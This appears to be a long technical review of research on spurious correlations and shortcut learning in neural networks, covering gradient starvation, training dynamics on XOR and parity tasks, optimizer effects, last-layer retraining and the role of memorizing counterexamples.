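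In a small demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned to classify points in a plane that belonged to two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training and several standard forms of regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

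The same paper also intervened on the proposed mechanism by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. This penalty discourages very large margins, which keeps the gradient from vanishing on examples that the network already classifies correctly using one feature. In the theory, this removes the coupling between features.

One test used handwritten digits in which colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images and 10% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% with ordinary training to 68.4% with the penalty. On images with the digits removed and only the colour left, both networks still classified by colour, but the penalized network was much less confident, so a digit's shape could override the colour. This suggests that the penalty let the network learn shape as well as colour.

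That test is a poor measure of starvation, because the researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong. Shape could predict at most 75% of the training labels, so a network that followed colour had lower training error. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test distribution. Their experiment on celebrity photographs is less affected by label error, because the task was to recognize blond hair, which predicts the label directly. The person's sex was the spurious feature. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, though with a modified penalty that had four separately tuned settings.

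### A proof for the XOR task

These results describe either simplified networks or the end of training, but LaBonte and Muthukumar followed a nonlinear network throughout training. In their task from the previous section, the label depends on whether two of the d inputs agree (an exclusive-or, XOR). The shortcut x₃ matches the label in all but a minority share λ of examples, which corresponds to 1 − p above. Both layers of the network train together under logistic loss, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorize counterexamples.

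LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

- **Phase Ia** aligns signs. A unit supports the shortcut if its input weight on x₃ and its output weight have the same sign. At random starting values, about half the units have opposite signs. Each input weight starts out roughly √d times smaller than the output weight, so training soon pushes the mismatched ones through zero. This takes on the order of √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the step size.

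- **Phase Ib** is the exponential growth of the shortcut. As in the linear sketch, the input and output weights increase each other's gradients. The XOR weights also grow exponentially, at a comparable rate, but the initial push on them is weaker by a factor of √d, which is 100 for a network with 10,000 inputs. After about (log log d)/η steps, the network's answer on almost every input is simply the sign of x₃.

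- **Phase II** takes up most of training. Margins cluster around +γ in the majority group and −γ in the minority group, where γ is roughly the average squared weight on x₃. The weight on x₃ now grows at a rate proportional to 1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). This is the net push from the sketch, with γ in place of w. As γ rises, the growth slows but does not stop. The gradient on the XOR weights shrinks exponentially in γ, so they hardly grow at all.

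In Phase Ib, x₃ leads because its initial push is stronger. Both features compound at comparable rates, unlike in the linear example, where the better-correlated feature led because it compounded faster.

The theorem also shows that accuracy gets close to 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group within about (log d)/η steps. By then, it is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the first and at most d^(−C) on the second, for some large constant C. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that the same kind of network learns XOR within about this many steps when there is no shortcut.

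The theorem's main condition, that counterexamples become rarer as d grows, means that λ must be much smaller than 1/log d. The proof needs γ to keep rising until it reaches about log log d. By then, a typical majority example contributes only about e^(−γ), or 1/log d, to the gradient. If the minority share were larger than this, the counterexamples would contribute more to the gradient than the majority, and the weight on x₃ would stop growing. The condition is asymptotic, so it does not give a threshold for any particular network. Phases Ia and Ib do not require it.

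The result also shows that the network fails to learn XOR in the time it would otherwise have needed, but does not rule out the network learning it later.

### When the minority share stays constant

The theorem does not determine what happens when the share of counterexamples, λ, is fixed, as it is in most datasets. In that case, γ should stop rising near log((1 − λ)/λ), the settled weight from the sketch, and the XOR feature would keep some of its signal.

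In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 units, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the network could learn XOR if λ was large enough. The weight on x₃ grew, then shrank. After roughly 500 steps, several units had learned the XOR feature, while others kept the shortcut.

They also analysed a single idealized unit. Once the shortcut has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

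The first part, 2λ(1 − λ), is the remaining signal in the sketch. The logarithm appears because the shortcut has already enlarged the unit's output weight, which speeds up changes in its other input weights. From a starting weight of 0.001, the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut after about 27 units of time at λ = 0.05, 84 at λ = 0.01, and 570 at λ = 0.001. Once it does, the network classifies minority examples correctly.

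This calculation ignores how the growing XOR weight affects the margins, but that effect is small until shortly before the crossing. Networks with many units are harder to analyze. When λ is constant, the margins no longer cluster at two opposite values, as the proof for Phase II requires. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full analysis open. Their proof is also limited to two-layer networks, inputs of ±1, and a single shortcut.

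*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) studied constant shares in small transformers. Each input was a list of five integers from 0 to 19. The label was whether their sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. A run counted as successful if the network at some point classified all 2,048 held-out counterexamples correctly.

One-layer transformers with a single attention head behaved much as the starvation account predicts. They succeeded in 10 of 30 runs when the shortcut was uninformative, in 2 when it was right 70% of the time, and in none when it was right 90% of the time. At the end of training, the average gradient from counterexamples was 2.4 times as large as the average gradient from majority examples in the 70% condition, and 8.8 times as large in the 90% condition. The sketch predicts a ratio of p/(1 − p), where p is how often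 the shortcut is right, which gives 2.3 at 70% and 9 at 90%.

This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because any stall in training would produce the same ratio. When training stalls, the total gradients from the two groups must cancel, so the ratio of their average gradients must be p/(1 − p). The measurement confirms that the one-layer networks were stuck on the shortcut, but it doesn't identify the cause.

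Two-layer transformers with two heads showed the opposite trend, succeeding more often when the shortcut was more accurate. They succeeded in none of 30 runs when the shortcut was uninformative, in 13 when it was right 70% of the time, and in 23 when it was right 90% of the time. Most of them first followed the shortcut, then stopped following it a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data later. Some returned to it afterwards, especially with stronger weight decay.

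Chou and Hoang propose that learning the shortcut helps because the majority examples then contribute little to the gradient, leaving the counterexamples to dominate it. The sketch does not support this benefit, since the core feature's total signal falls from 0.5 to 0.18 when p is 0.9, even though each counterexample contributes a larger share of it. Alternatively, the shortcut may help by teaching part of the task. A network that can detect whether the largest number is odd has already learned some of what it needs to detect whether the sum is odd, while a network with an uninformative shortcut must learn everything at once.

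Their evidence is correlational and cannot distinguish between these explanations. The benefit of a second layer also disappeared on a harder task involving remainders after division by three. Still, the runs show that a network can rely almost entirely on a shortcut for thousands of passes and then learn the core feature.

### Other optimizers

The XOR theorem concerns SGD, but many networks train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. In the extreme case, only the gradient's sign matters, and every weight moves by the same amount per step. A feature with a weak signal would then grow as fast as one with a strong signal, so an early lead would not grow, and starvation would matter less as long as the signal kept its sign.

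In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. In their data, a straight boundary based on one coordinate nearly separates the classes, and using a second coordinate as well allows a more accurate, bent boundary. Gradient descent uses only the first coordinate, while the sign-based version of Adam uses both. Their proof uses a loss whose gradient never shrinks, which rules out starvation as the cause, so the way the weights grow is enough to produce the preference for the simpler feature.

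They also added a small coloured patch to images of handwritten digits, whose colour indicated the class, and swapped the colours at test time. A network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the test images correctly, and one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. In a harder task, each image showed a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so most of the reliance on the digit remained after changing the optimizer. Adam also failed to restore the curved boundary in the crescent experiment of *Gradient Starvation*.

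## What remains after the core feature has been learned

A network that starts out following a spurious feature can still learn the core feature later, as some of Chou and Hoang's transformers did. The spurious feature might then disappear from the network, stay encoded without affecting the answers, or continue to affect them. The XOR theorem does not cover this stage because its analysis ends while the network is still following the shortcut. The most detailed evidence comes from *Complexity Matters* (2024), in which Qiu, Kuang and Goel tracked both kinds of feature in small networks throughout training and concluded that networks keep their spurious features. Experiments with other optimizer settings seem to contradict this conclusion.

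### The parity and staircase tasks

Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. One set of entries determines the core feature, a separate set determines the spurious feature, and the rest are irrelevant. The label always equals the core feature. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction p (λ in the paper) of the examples, so at p = 0.5 it carries no information about the label.

Qiu and colleagues used parity and staircase functions as the features. A parity function multiplies its inputs together. In a typical run, the spurious feature was the product of 4 inputs and the core feature the product of 10. A staircase function adds up products of increasing length, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and returns +1 if the total is zero or more and −1 otherwise. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, because each term helps it find the next. The time needed to learn a staircase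 therefore grows polynomially with the number of inputs, whereas it grows exponentially for parity, which can't be learned in steps.

The standard network had two layers and 100 ReLU units, and was trained with SGD at a step size of 0.0001. Every batch contained new examples, so the network could not memorize counterexamples.

The researchers measured each feature in two ways. The first is the correlation between the network's predicted class and the feature, on data where the two features are independent. The second, the decoded correlation, measures how well the hidden layer encodes the feature. To compute it, they kept the hidden layer fixed, refitted the last layer on balanced data to predict the feature, and measured the correlation again. For both measures, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

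The first measure, output correlation, cannot detect a feature that the network keeps but does not use in its predictions. On balanced data, the core and spurious features disagree half the time, and the prediction can then match only one of them. The two output correlations therefore add up to at most 1, so if a network's predictions always match the core feature, its output correlation with the spurious feature must be 0. The decoded correlations, however, can both be 1 in the same network.

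### How the spurious feature delays the core feature

In the parity task, the network's predictions matched the spurious feature almost completely before the core feature appeared, but in the staircase task the network learned both features together. This makes sense because the first term of either staircase is a single input, which is easy to learn. Methods for detecting shortcuts therefore cannot safely rely on a network learning the shortcut first.

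The time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until p reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at p = 0.99, but with a fixed training set it ended up less accurate.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold. One is that the spurious feature has a stronger initial gradient than the core feature only if p is high enough. The other is that spurious neurons are harder to unlearn when p is high. But for products of 4 and 10 inputs, in lists of about 20, their formula for the initial gradients shows the spurious feature's gradient becoming the stronger one near p = 0.52.

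There may be no real threshold. Qiu and colleagues also show that once the network has learned the spurious feature, the core feature's gradient is multiplied by 4p(1 − p), as in the sketch in the previous section. This slows learning of the core feature by a factor of 1.6 at p = 0.8 and 25 at p = 0.99, so a plot of the slowdown against p would look flat and then steep, although the formula is smooth.

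### Separate neurons for the two features

Late in training, the hidden neurons fell into two groups, with large weights either on the core inputs or on the spurious ones. Almost all the neurons that had learned the spurious feature early continued to compute it. Other neurons, which had not responded to the spurious inputs at the start, learned the core feature. In a four-layer network, the core neurons in each layer mostly took their input from core neurons in the layer below, so the two groups formed separate subnetworks.

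A neuron that has learned a spurious feature is unlikely to switch to the core feature. If its weights on the spurious inputs are large enough, those inputs alone determine whether it is active. Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient for its weights on the core inputs is then zero, assuming that the rest of the network already responds uniformly to each feature. These neurons also take up capacity, so a very small network might never learn the core feature.

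The evidence for separate subnetworks in image classifiers is much weaker. The researchers refitted the last layer of a Waterbirds network twice, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background, and counted the neurons that received substantial weight. They found 135 for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in common. But two sets of these sizes drawn at random from the 1,622 neurons active before the refitting would also share about 6. On CelebA, the two sets shared 12 neurons, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The two features can therefore be read out from mostly different neurons, but these counts don't show that training separated them.

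### The weight that stays on the spurious feature

Qiu and colleagues observed some forgetting of the spurious feature, but only when the spurious correlation was weak. At about p = 0.6, the decoded spurious correlation and the total weight in the spurious subnetwork both fell as the network learned the core feature. At p = 0.9, both stayed high long after the network had learned the core feature, and the total weight did so even with a penalty on large weights.

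The loss function explains much of this. Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum of the two features, with weight C on the core feature and S on the spurious one. The margin is C + S on majority examples and C − S on minority examples, so the average logistic loss is

p log(1 + e^(−C−S)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^(−C+S)).

When C is zero, the best value of S is log(p/(1 − p)), the settled weight from the previous section. Qiu and colleagues say that the best S falls to zero in the limit as C grows, but minimizing the loss over S for each fixed C shows that it falls only to half its starting value. This correction strengthens their case, because the spurious feature still helps lower the loss however strong the core feature becomes.

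| Share of examples where the spurious feature is right (p) | Best spurious weight before the core feature is learned | Best spurious weight when the core weight is large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

For example, if p is 0.9 and C has reached 5, the best S is 1.11. The margin is then 6.11 on majority examples and 3.89 on minority examples. The network classifies both correctly, but it gives the wrong class a probability of 0.2% on majority examples and 2% on minority examples. The spurious feature still affects the network's confidence, though not its predicted class. This could cause errors on inputs where the core feature is faint, such as a blurred photograph of a bird.

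### What last-layer retraining changes

Last-layer retraining keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new final layer, usually on data where the spurious feature is balanced. Balancing sets p to 0.5 in the formula above, which makes the best S zero. Qiu and colleagues compared the average last-layer weights on the two groups of neurons before and after retraining.

| Last layer | Parity: core neurons | Parity: spurious neurons | Staircase: core neurons | Staircase: spurious neurons |
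|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the skewed data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Balanced retraining almost eliminated the network's use of the spurious neurons but left the neurons unchanged. Later refitting the last layer on skewed data could bring the reliance back. In the parity task, the spurious neurons' average weight was 16 times as large after skewed retraining as after balanced retraining.

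Refitting the last layer on balanced data can also make a large difference in image classifiers. Vasudeva and colleagues used SGD to train a network on digits stacked above photographs of cars and trucks. Blacking out the digits raised its worst-group accuracy only from 0.8% to 1.7%, so its answers made almost no use of the vehicles. Refitting the last layer raised the accuracy to 71.0%. The hidden layers therefore encoded a good deal about the vehicles that the original last layer had not used.

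Retraining cannot recover what the hidden layers never learned. Qiu and colleagues built a harder version of this task, with cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as the spurious one. The correlation between the network's output and the core feature was 0.375 after ordinary training and rose to 0.55 after retraining on balanced data. It was 0.70 in a network trained on balanced data from the start.

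Some earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helps even if the new data are as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural collapse could explain this. In neural collapse, a network's internal activity becomes nearly identical for all training examples of a class. Majority examples would dominate this common pattern and bias the last layer, while new examples, which had not collapsed, would allow a better fit. But on four standard benchmarks, the researchers did not find collapse within the usual length of training.

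Retraining appears to help mainly because the new data are better balanced. When the new data had the same balance as the training set, retraining did no better than ordinary training. Two methods that had seemed to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly, one by equalizing the classes and the other by giving more weight to examples that the first network handled badly.

This seems to conflict with the table above, where retraining on skewed data also shifted weight towards the core neurons. Regularization probably explains the difference. Qiu and colleagues report that such retraining helps when combined with a heavy penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which can remove weaker features. Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty.

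### Where in the network the damage occurs

Retraining the last layer would be enough if most of the damage were there. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer. The images came from CelebA, Waterbirds, and a set of small photographs with a handwritten digit strongly superimposed in one corner. Each dataset had a clean version, in which the spurious cue was unrelated to the label, and a skewed version, in which the cue matched the label in all but about 1 in 128 images.

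In one experiment, some blocks of each network learned from clean images and the rest from skewed ones. Encoding of the spurious feature was measured by how much of the extra error was avoided when the early blocks trained on clean images and the later blocks on skewed ones. Forgetting of the core feature was measured by how much extra error remained when the arrangement was reversed. All blocks trained at the same time so that the later ones could adapt to the earlier ones, as they do in ordinary training.

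No single block accounted for the whole effect. The paper concludes that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the core feature, but which layers encode the shortcut depends on the cue. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding of the superimposed digit. On CelebA, where the spurious feature is the person's sex, 59–65% of the encoding arose in the fifth block, just before the final layer.

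The result for forgetting was more consistent. In fine-tuned networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, training only the final linear layer on clean data removed 67–88% of the extra error counted as forgetting. The word "forgetting" is misleading here because the information about the core feature was still available to that layer.

For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the skew raised the error rate on clean test images from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training the last layer on clean images would undo about 11 of those 16 percentage points, and the other 5 came from earlier layers. This helps explain why last-layer retraining works well but still falls short of training on balanced data from the start.

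Training a new classifier on an earlier layer may recover more than retraining the last layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often more useful than the last hidden layer when the data distribution shifts. In some cases, classifiers on earlier layers trained without any data from the new distribution did about as well as last-layer retraining that used such data.

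### Features that never predicted the label

In the cases so far, the spurious feature persisted because it helped lower the loss. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks can also learn features uncorrelated with the label. In the paper's model, each input is a sum of many core and background features. The core features point in opposite directions for the two classes, and the strength of each background feature is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the label.

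For one model of data with core and background features, a two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD provably learns to classify well but also puts weight on the background features. Weight decay does not prevent this. If the background features turn negative in deployment, the network fails, even though the core features alone still identify the class perfectly.

A ReLU neuron can learn a background feature that is equally strong in both classes because it learns only from the examples that activate it. Suppose a neuron supports the positive class and is active on 90% of positive examples but only 30% of negative ones. A background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in both classes. Positive examples push the neuron's weight on this feature up and negative examples push it down, but three times as many positive examples activate the neuron. If each example pushes equally hard, the net push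 is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.15. In a linear network, every example contributes, so the pushes cancel.

Such a background feature is not spurious in the sense used here, because it does not predict the label even in training. It can still do the same kind of harm, and it would be harder to remove because the same neuron responds to both it and the core feature. A new last layer therefore cannot keep one and discard the other.

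This seems to conflict with the clean division into subnetworks that Qiu and colleagues found, but their data may have hidden the effect. Their irrelevant inputs are +1 and −1 equally often, so they average zero, which would make the push in the calculation above vanish at the start of training. Features in real images, such as the amount of green in the background, often do not average zero.

Zhang and colleagues connect their theory to an experiment with image networks such as CLIP, which stay fairly accurate when the type of image changes. They trained new networks to reproduce the internal activity of these robust networks, then fitted linear classifiers to the originals and the copies. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar kinds of images, but on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap between standard networks and the originals. Spurious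 correlations in the originals' activity should affect the originals and copies similarly, so they probably don't explain the difference. The result is consistent with contamination but does not show that contamination caused it.

### Large steps can reset spurious neurons

Qiu and colleagues trained with very small steps, but *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that larger steps make networks rely less on spurious features. One of its tests used the parity data, with p = 0.9, a fixed set of 10,000 training examples and step sizes from 0.01 to 0.75. Each network trained until it classified every training example correctly. Accuracy on balanced test data rose from 55.3% to 85.7% as the step size increased.

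The effect also appeared in image networks. On digits whose colour usually matched the label, a ResNet-18's balanced accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, depending on the step size. Smaller batches had a similar effect to larger steps on these digits. On CelebA, a vision transformer's worst-group accuracy rose only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

The proposed mechanism begins while the network relies on the spurious feature. Large steps make the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident, even on the counterexamples it gets wrong. Those examples then dominate the gradient.

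The sketch from the previous section shows how this could work. At p = 0.9, small steps let the spurious weight settle at 2.2, where the gradients from the majority examples and the counterexamples cancel. If a large step carries the weight to 6, each counterexample contributes 0.998 to the gradient and each majority example only 0.0025. The counterexamples, though only a tenth of the data, then supply 98% of the gradient and push the weight back down.

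At that point, the core feature's signal has fallen from 0.18 to 0.10, so the benefit would have to come from the next step. If the spurious weight overshoots on the way down and lands near zero, the core feature's signal rises towards 0.5, its value before the network learned the spurious feature. The core feature can then grow again.

Some direct evidence supports such resets. In a network trained on coloured digits with a step size of 0.1, most neurons that responded more to the digit than to its colour early in training still did so at the end. Neurons that responded more to colour were much less likely to stay that way. In one example, a neuron's use of colour grew, then dropped after a large gradient update. The researchers say only that counterexamples "presumably" drove the update. Across several datasets, balanced accuracy was also higher when counterexamples' peak share of the training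 loss was higher.

The accompanying theory provides less support. It shows that the gradient on the spurious subnetwork becomes far larger than the gradient on the core subnetwork, but assumes that the core subnetwork has already reached a stable rule. Qiu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that the spurious subnetwork is stable while the core one develops, so neither theory can establish which subnetwork survives.

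The benefit of large steps seems to arise early. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 after about 1,000 steps preserved nearly all the gain in test accuracy. On the coloured digits, balanced accuracy changed little when training continued long after the network classified every training image correctly. Large steps may therefore keep a spurious feature from becoming entrenched, rather than slowly remove it afterwards.

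### Adam leaves less of the spurious feature to decode

Vasudeva and colleagues provide a more direct challenge because they used Qiu and colleagues' decoding test. They trained three-layer networks on a staircase task with 50 inputs and p = 0.9. The core feature depended on 8 of the inputs, and the spurious feature was a single input. They compared SGD and Adam at similar training losses.

| Optimizer | Test accuracy | Decoded core correlation | Decoded spurious correlation |
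|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.6% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Adam | 97.9% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

The network trained with Adam encoded the core feature well and the spurious feature poorly, even though the latter predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. A strong correlation therefore does not guarantee that a network keeps a feature. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that Adam makes the network more likely to forget the spurious feature or give it less weight. The final values alone do not show whether the network had ever encoded it more strongly.

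The figures for SGD provide little evidence about forgetting, because that network may hardly have begun to use the core feature. If the test data had the same skew as the training data, a network that followed the spurious feature alone would score 90%, about the same as the SGD network. Comparing the two networks when they had learned the core feature equally well would be a better test.

The task also makes decoding harder to interpret. A linear classifier can often recover a single input from untrained hidden layers, but usually can't recover a product of four inputs. A high decoded correlation is therefore weaker evidence of learning in this task than in the parity task. Adam's low value is also striking, because the network encoded the feature poorly even though it required no computation.

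### Do networks forget spurious features?

The results on step size do not directly contradict Qiu and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. *Large Learning Rates* reports accuracy, which parts of the input influence the output, and how selectively neurons respond. A neuron counts as favouring the core feature if it responds more to that feature than to the spurious one, so it can still carry information about both. A network could do well on all these measures even if a refitted last layer could recover the spurious feature perfectly.

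The parity experiments also used step sizes between 100 and 7,500 times as large as the one Qiu and colleagues used, which may be enough to change neurons that small steps barely affect. The training set in the parity experiments was fixed, so a network trained with small steps could memorize the counterexamples instead of learning the core feature from them. Qiu and colleagues used new examples in every batch, which rules out memorization and could explain why their networks learned the core feature even with tiny steps.

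The Adam result cannot be explained by a difference in measures, and it is the best evidence that a network can learn the core feature without retaining much of a strongly correlated spurious one, though it comes from one small task with an unusually simple spurious feature. I would therefore limit the claim that networks retain spurious features to training on strong correlations using SGD with small steps, where both the experiments and the loss function support it. Decoding both features throughout training, with large steps and with Adam, would show whether these settings erase a spurious feature or prevent the network from ever encoding it strongly.

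## How the training data decide which features persist

Unlike the networks in Qiu and colleagues' parity task, most classifiers train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, so they can memorize the counterexamples instead of learning the core feature from them. Whether they keep using the spurious feature then depends on how many counterexamples there are, how easily the network can memorize them, how noisy the core feature is, and how closely the spurious feature correlates with the label.

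### The cost of memorizing exceptions

When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss never reaches a minimum, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss. The weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of the max-margin classifier. Among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this one has the smallest squared norm (the sum of the squared weights).

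Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The spurious feature is +B or −B, and its sign matches the label in all but k examples. Each counterexample also contains noise of length R in a direction that no other example shares, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind one bird.

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, at a cost of 1. A classifier that uses the spurious feature needs a weight of 1/B to give the majority examples a margin of 1, which costs 1/B². The counterexamples then have a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 from its private noise. That takes a weight of 2/R and costs 4/R². The total is

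1/B² + 4k/R².

With B = 3 and R = 10, this is 0.11 + 0.04k, which is less than 1 up to k = 22. The formula does not depend on the size of the majority, so the limit is 22 counterexamples whether the training set has a hundred examples or a million.

The exact optimum blends the two solutions. If q is the objective value of the shortcut solution, the spurious feature contributes 1/(1 + q) of each majority example's margin and the core feature contributes the rest. On a new counterexample, the memorized noise doesn't help, so the margin is the core part minus the spurious part.

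| Counterexamples (k) | Cost of the shortcut solution (q) | Margin from the spurious feature | Margin from the core feature | Margin on a new counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.13 | −0.74 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| 22 | 0.99 | 0.502 | 0.498 | −0.004 |
| 50 | 2.11 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 4.11 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The blend misclassifies new counterexamples up to k = 22, exactly the range in which the pure shortcut solution is cheaper.

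In this example, ease of memorization soon matters more than availability. Making the spurious feature infinitely large would raise the limit only from 22 counterexamples to 24, while doubling the length of the private noise would raise it to 88. If the examples had no private noise, a single counterexample would reduce the weight on the spurious feature to zero. Real networks only approximate this rule, because they are nonlinear and train for a finite time. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that overparameterized models are especially prone to memorizing the exceptions. The next section explains how Sagawa and colleagues linked this problem to model size and upweighting.

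### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur introduced the argument from norms in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). They found two separate reasons why classifiers rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature is perfectly predictive and easy to use.

The worked example assumes that the core feature is equally strong in every input, which is not true of real images. Nagarajan and colleagues represented images of handwritten digits with a large set of random ReLU features and fitted max-margin classifiers to them. The norm of the classifier's weights grew with the number of training images, probably because larger samples contain more unusual and difficult ones. Because the minority group is small, using the core feature to classify only that group takes a much smaller norm than using it to classify everything.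 They call this gap geometric skew. It lets a classifier reach a smaller norm by using the spurious feature for the majority and relying on the core feature only for the minority.

They prove that a spurious feature of size 1 gets a weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, where r is the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for all the data. When r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. When r is close to 1, the weight is close to zero. For values in between, the bounds are loose (at r = 0.25, they allow anything from 0 to 3). Unlike in the worked example, the size of the majority now matters, because each additional majority example can increase the norm needed to rely on the core feature.

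The second cause, statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent early. Without the private noise, the max-margin classifier in the worked example ignores the spurious feature. As in the previous section, the best spurious weight settles at a fixed value once the core weight is large, while the core weight grows only with the logarithm of the training time. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this kind on the ratio, and both increase with the strength of the correlation.

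One experiment isolated statistical skew in neural networks by making two copies of a set of images and adding a spurious cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. The matching copy was then duplicated until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change the max-margin solution, because they add no new constraints. Yet networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the cue, both for digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. The fraction of counterexamples can therefore matter even when their number stays the same. In classifiers built on language models, however, the number seems to matter more, as a later section describes.

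### Why cross-entropy can prefer the shortcut

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the preference for large margins. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs: a perfect core feature of size 1, a spurious feature of size 10 that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise inputs. After 50,000 passes, the model classified all the training examples correctly. On new data, it correctly classified about 90% of majority examples, where the spurious feature matched the label, and 30% of minority examples, where it didn't.

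The max-margin classifier provably relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature if counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data, the spurious feature is large enough, and there are enough noise inputs for each counterexample. The proof constructs a classifier whose weights on the noise inputs are the sum of the counterexamples' noise. With d inputs, this raises each counterexample's margin in proportion to d, but disturbs the majority's margins only in proportion to √d. The result can hold even when there are fewer inputs than training examples, so the model need not be overparameterized.

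Their experiment probably reflects slow training as well. It had about 100 counterexamples, each with noise of squared length about 298. By the formula from the worked example, using the shortcut and memorizing the counterexamples requires a squared weight norm of 1/100 + 400/298, or about 1.35, while using the core feature requires only 1. The true figure for memorizing is higher than this estimate because the noise directions overlap. The max-margin classifier should therefore favour the core feature, and a model that followed the shortcut after 50,000 passes had presumably not reached the max-margin solution.

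As a remedy, Puli and colleagues proposed losses that penalize margins above a set level, which encourages every example to have the same margin. They prove that a linear classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature if there are fewer inputs than examples. Without that condition, equal margins are not enough, because the classifier that memorizes the exceptions in the worked example also has a margin of exactly 1 on every training example. The new losses still reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, perhaps because they weaken the majority's advantage early in training, before the network has memorized anything.

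*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of memorization by removing the noise from a nearly identical task. The model trained without noise learned the spurious feature first, but then switched to the core feature and classified new counterexamples correctly. When the noise was present, the model memorized the counterexamples and kept relying on the spurious feature.

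They then designed a training method that discourages memorization. It adjusts the loss on each training example using a prediction from a network that never trained on that example, so that examples the other network gets wrong count more than those it gets right. Without group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on a set of online comments. Because the adjustment also gives counterexamples more influence, these gains do not show how much of the original problem was due to memorization.

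There is also some evidence of memorization inside image networks. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues set to zero the one, two or three channels (groups of units that share weights) with the largest gradients in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points in the minority groups and by about 2 points in the majority groups. Minority examples usually have smaller margins, so almost any damage to the network would affect them more. A better sign of memorization is that accuracy on new minority examples stayed relatively stable. But the intact network classified only 48% and 70% of the training examples in the two minority groups correctly, so there were many it had not memorized.

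### Noise in the core feature

So far the core feature has predicted the label perfectly. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what happens when it does not. In their model, the label is the core feature plus some noise, and the spurious feature is the label plus noise of its own. The lowest training loss gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

(spurious noise variance) / (core noise variance + spurious noise variance).

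If the core feature is noiseless, its share is 100%. If the noise in the core feature has a variance of 0.04 and the noise in the spurious feature has a variance of 0.01, the core feature's share is 20%, however long training lasts.

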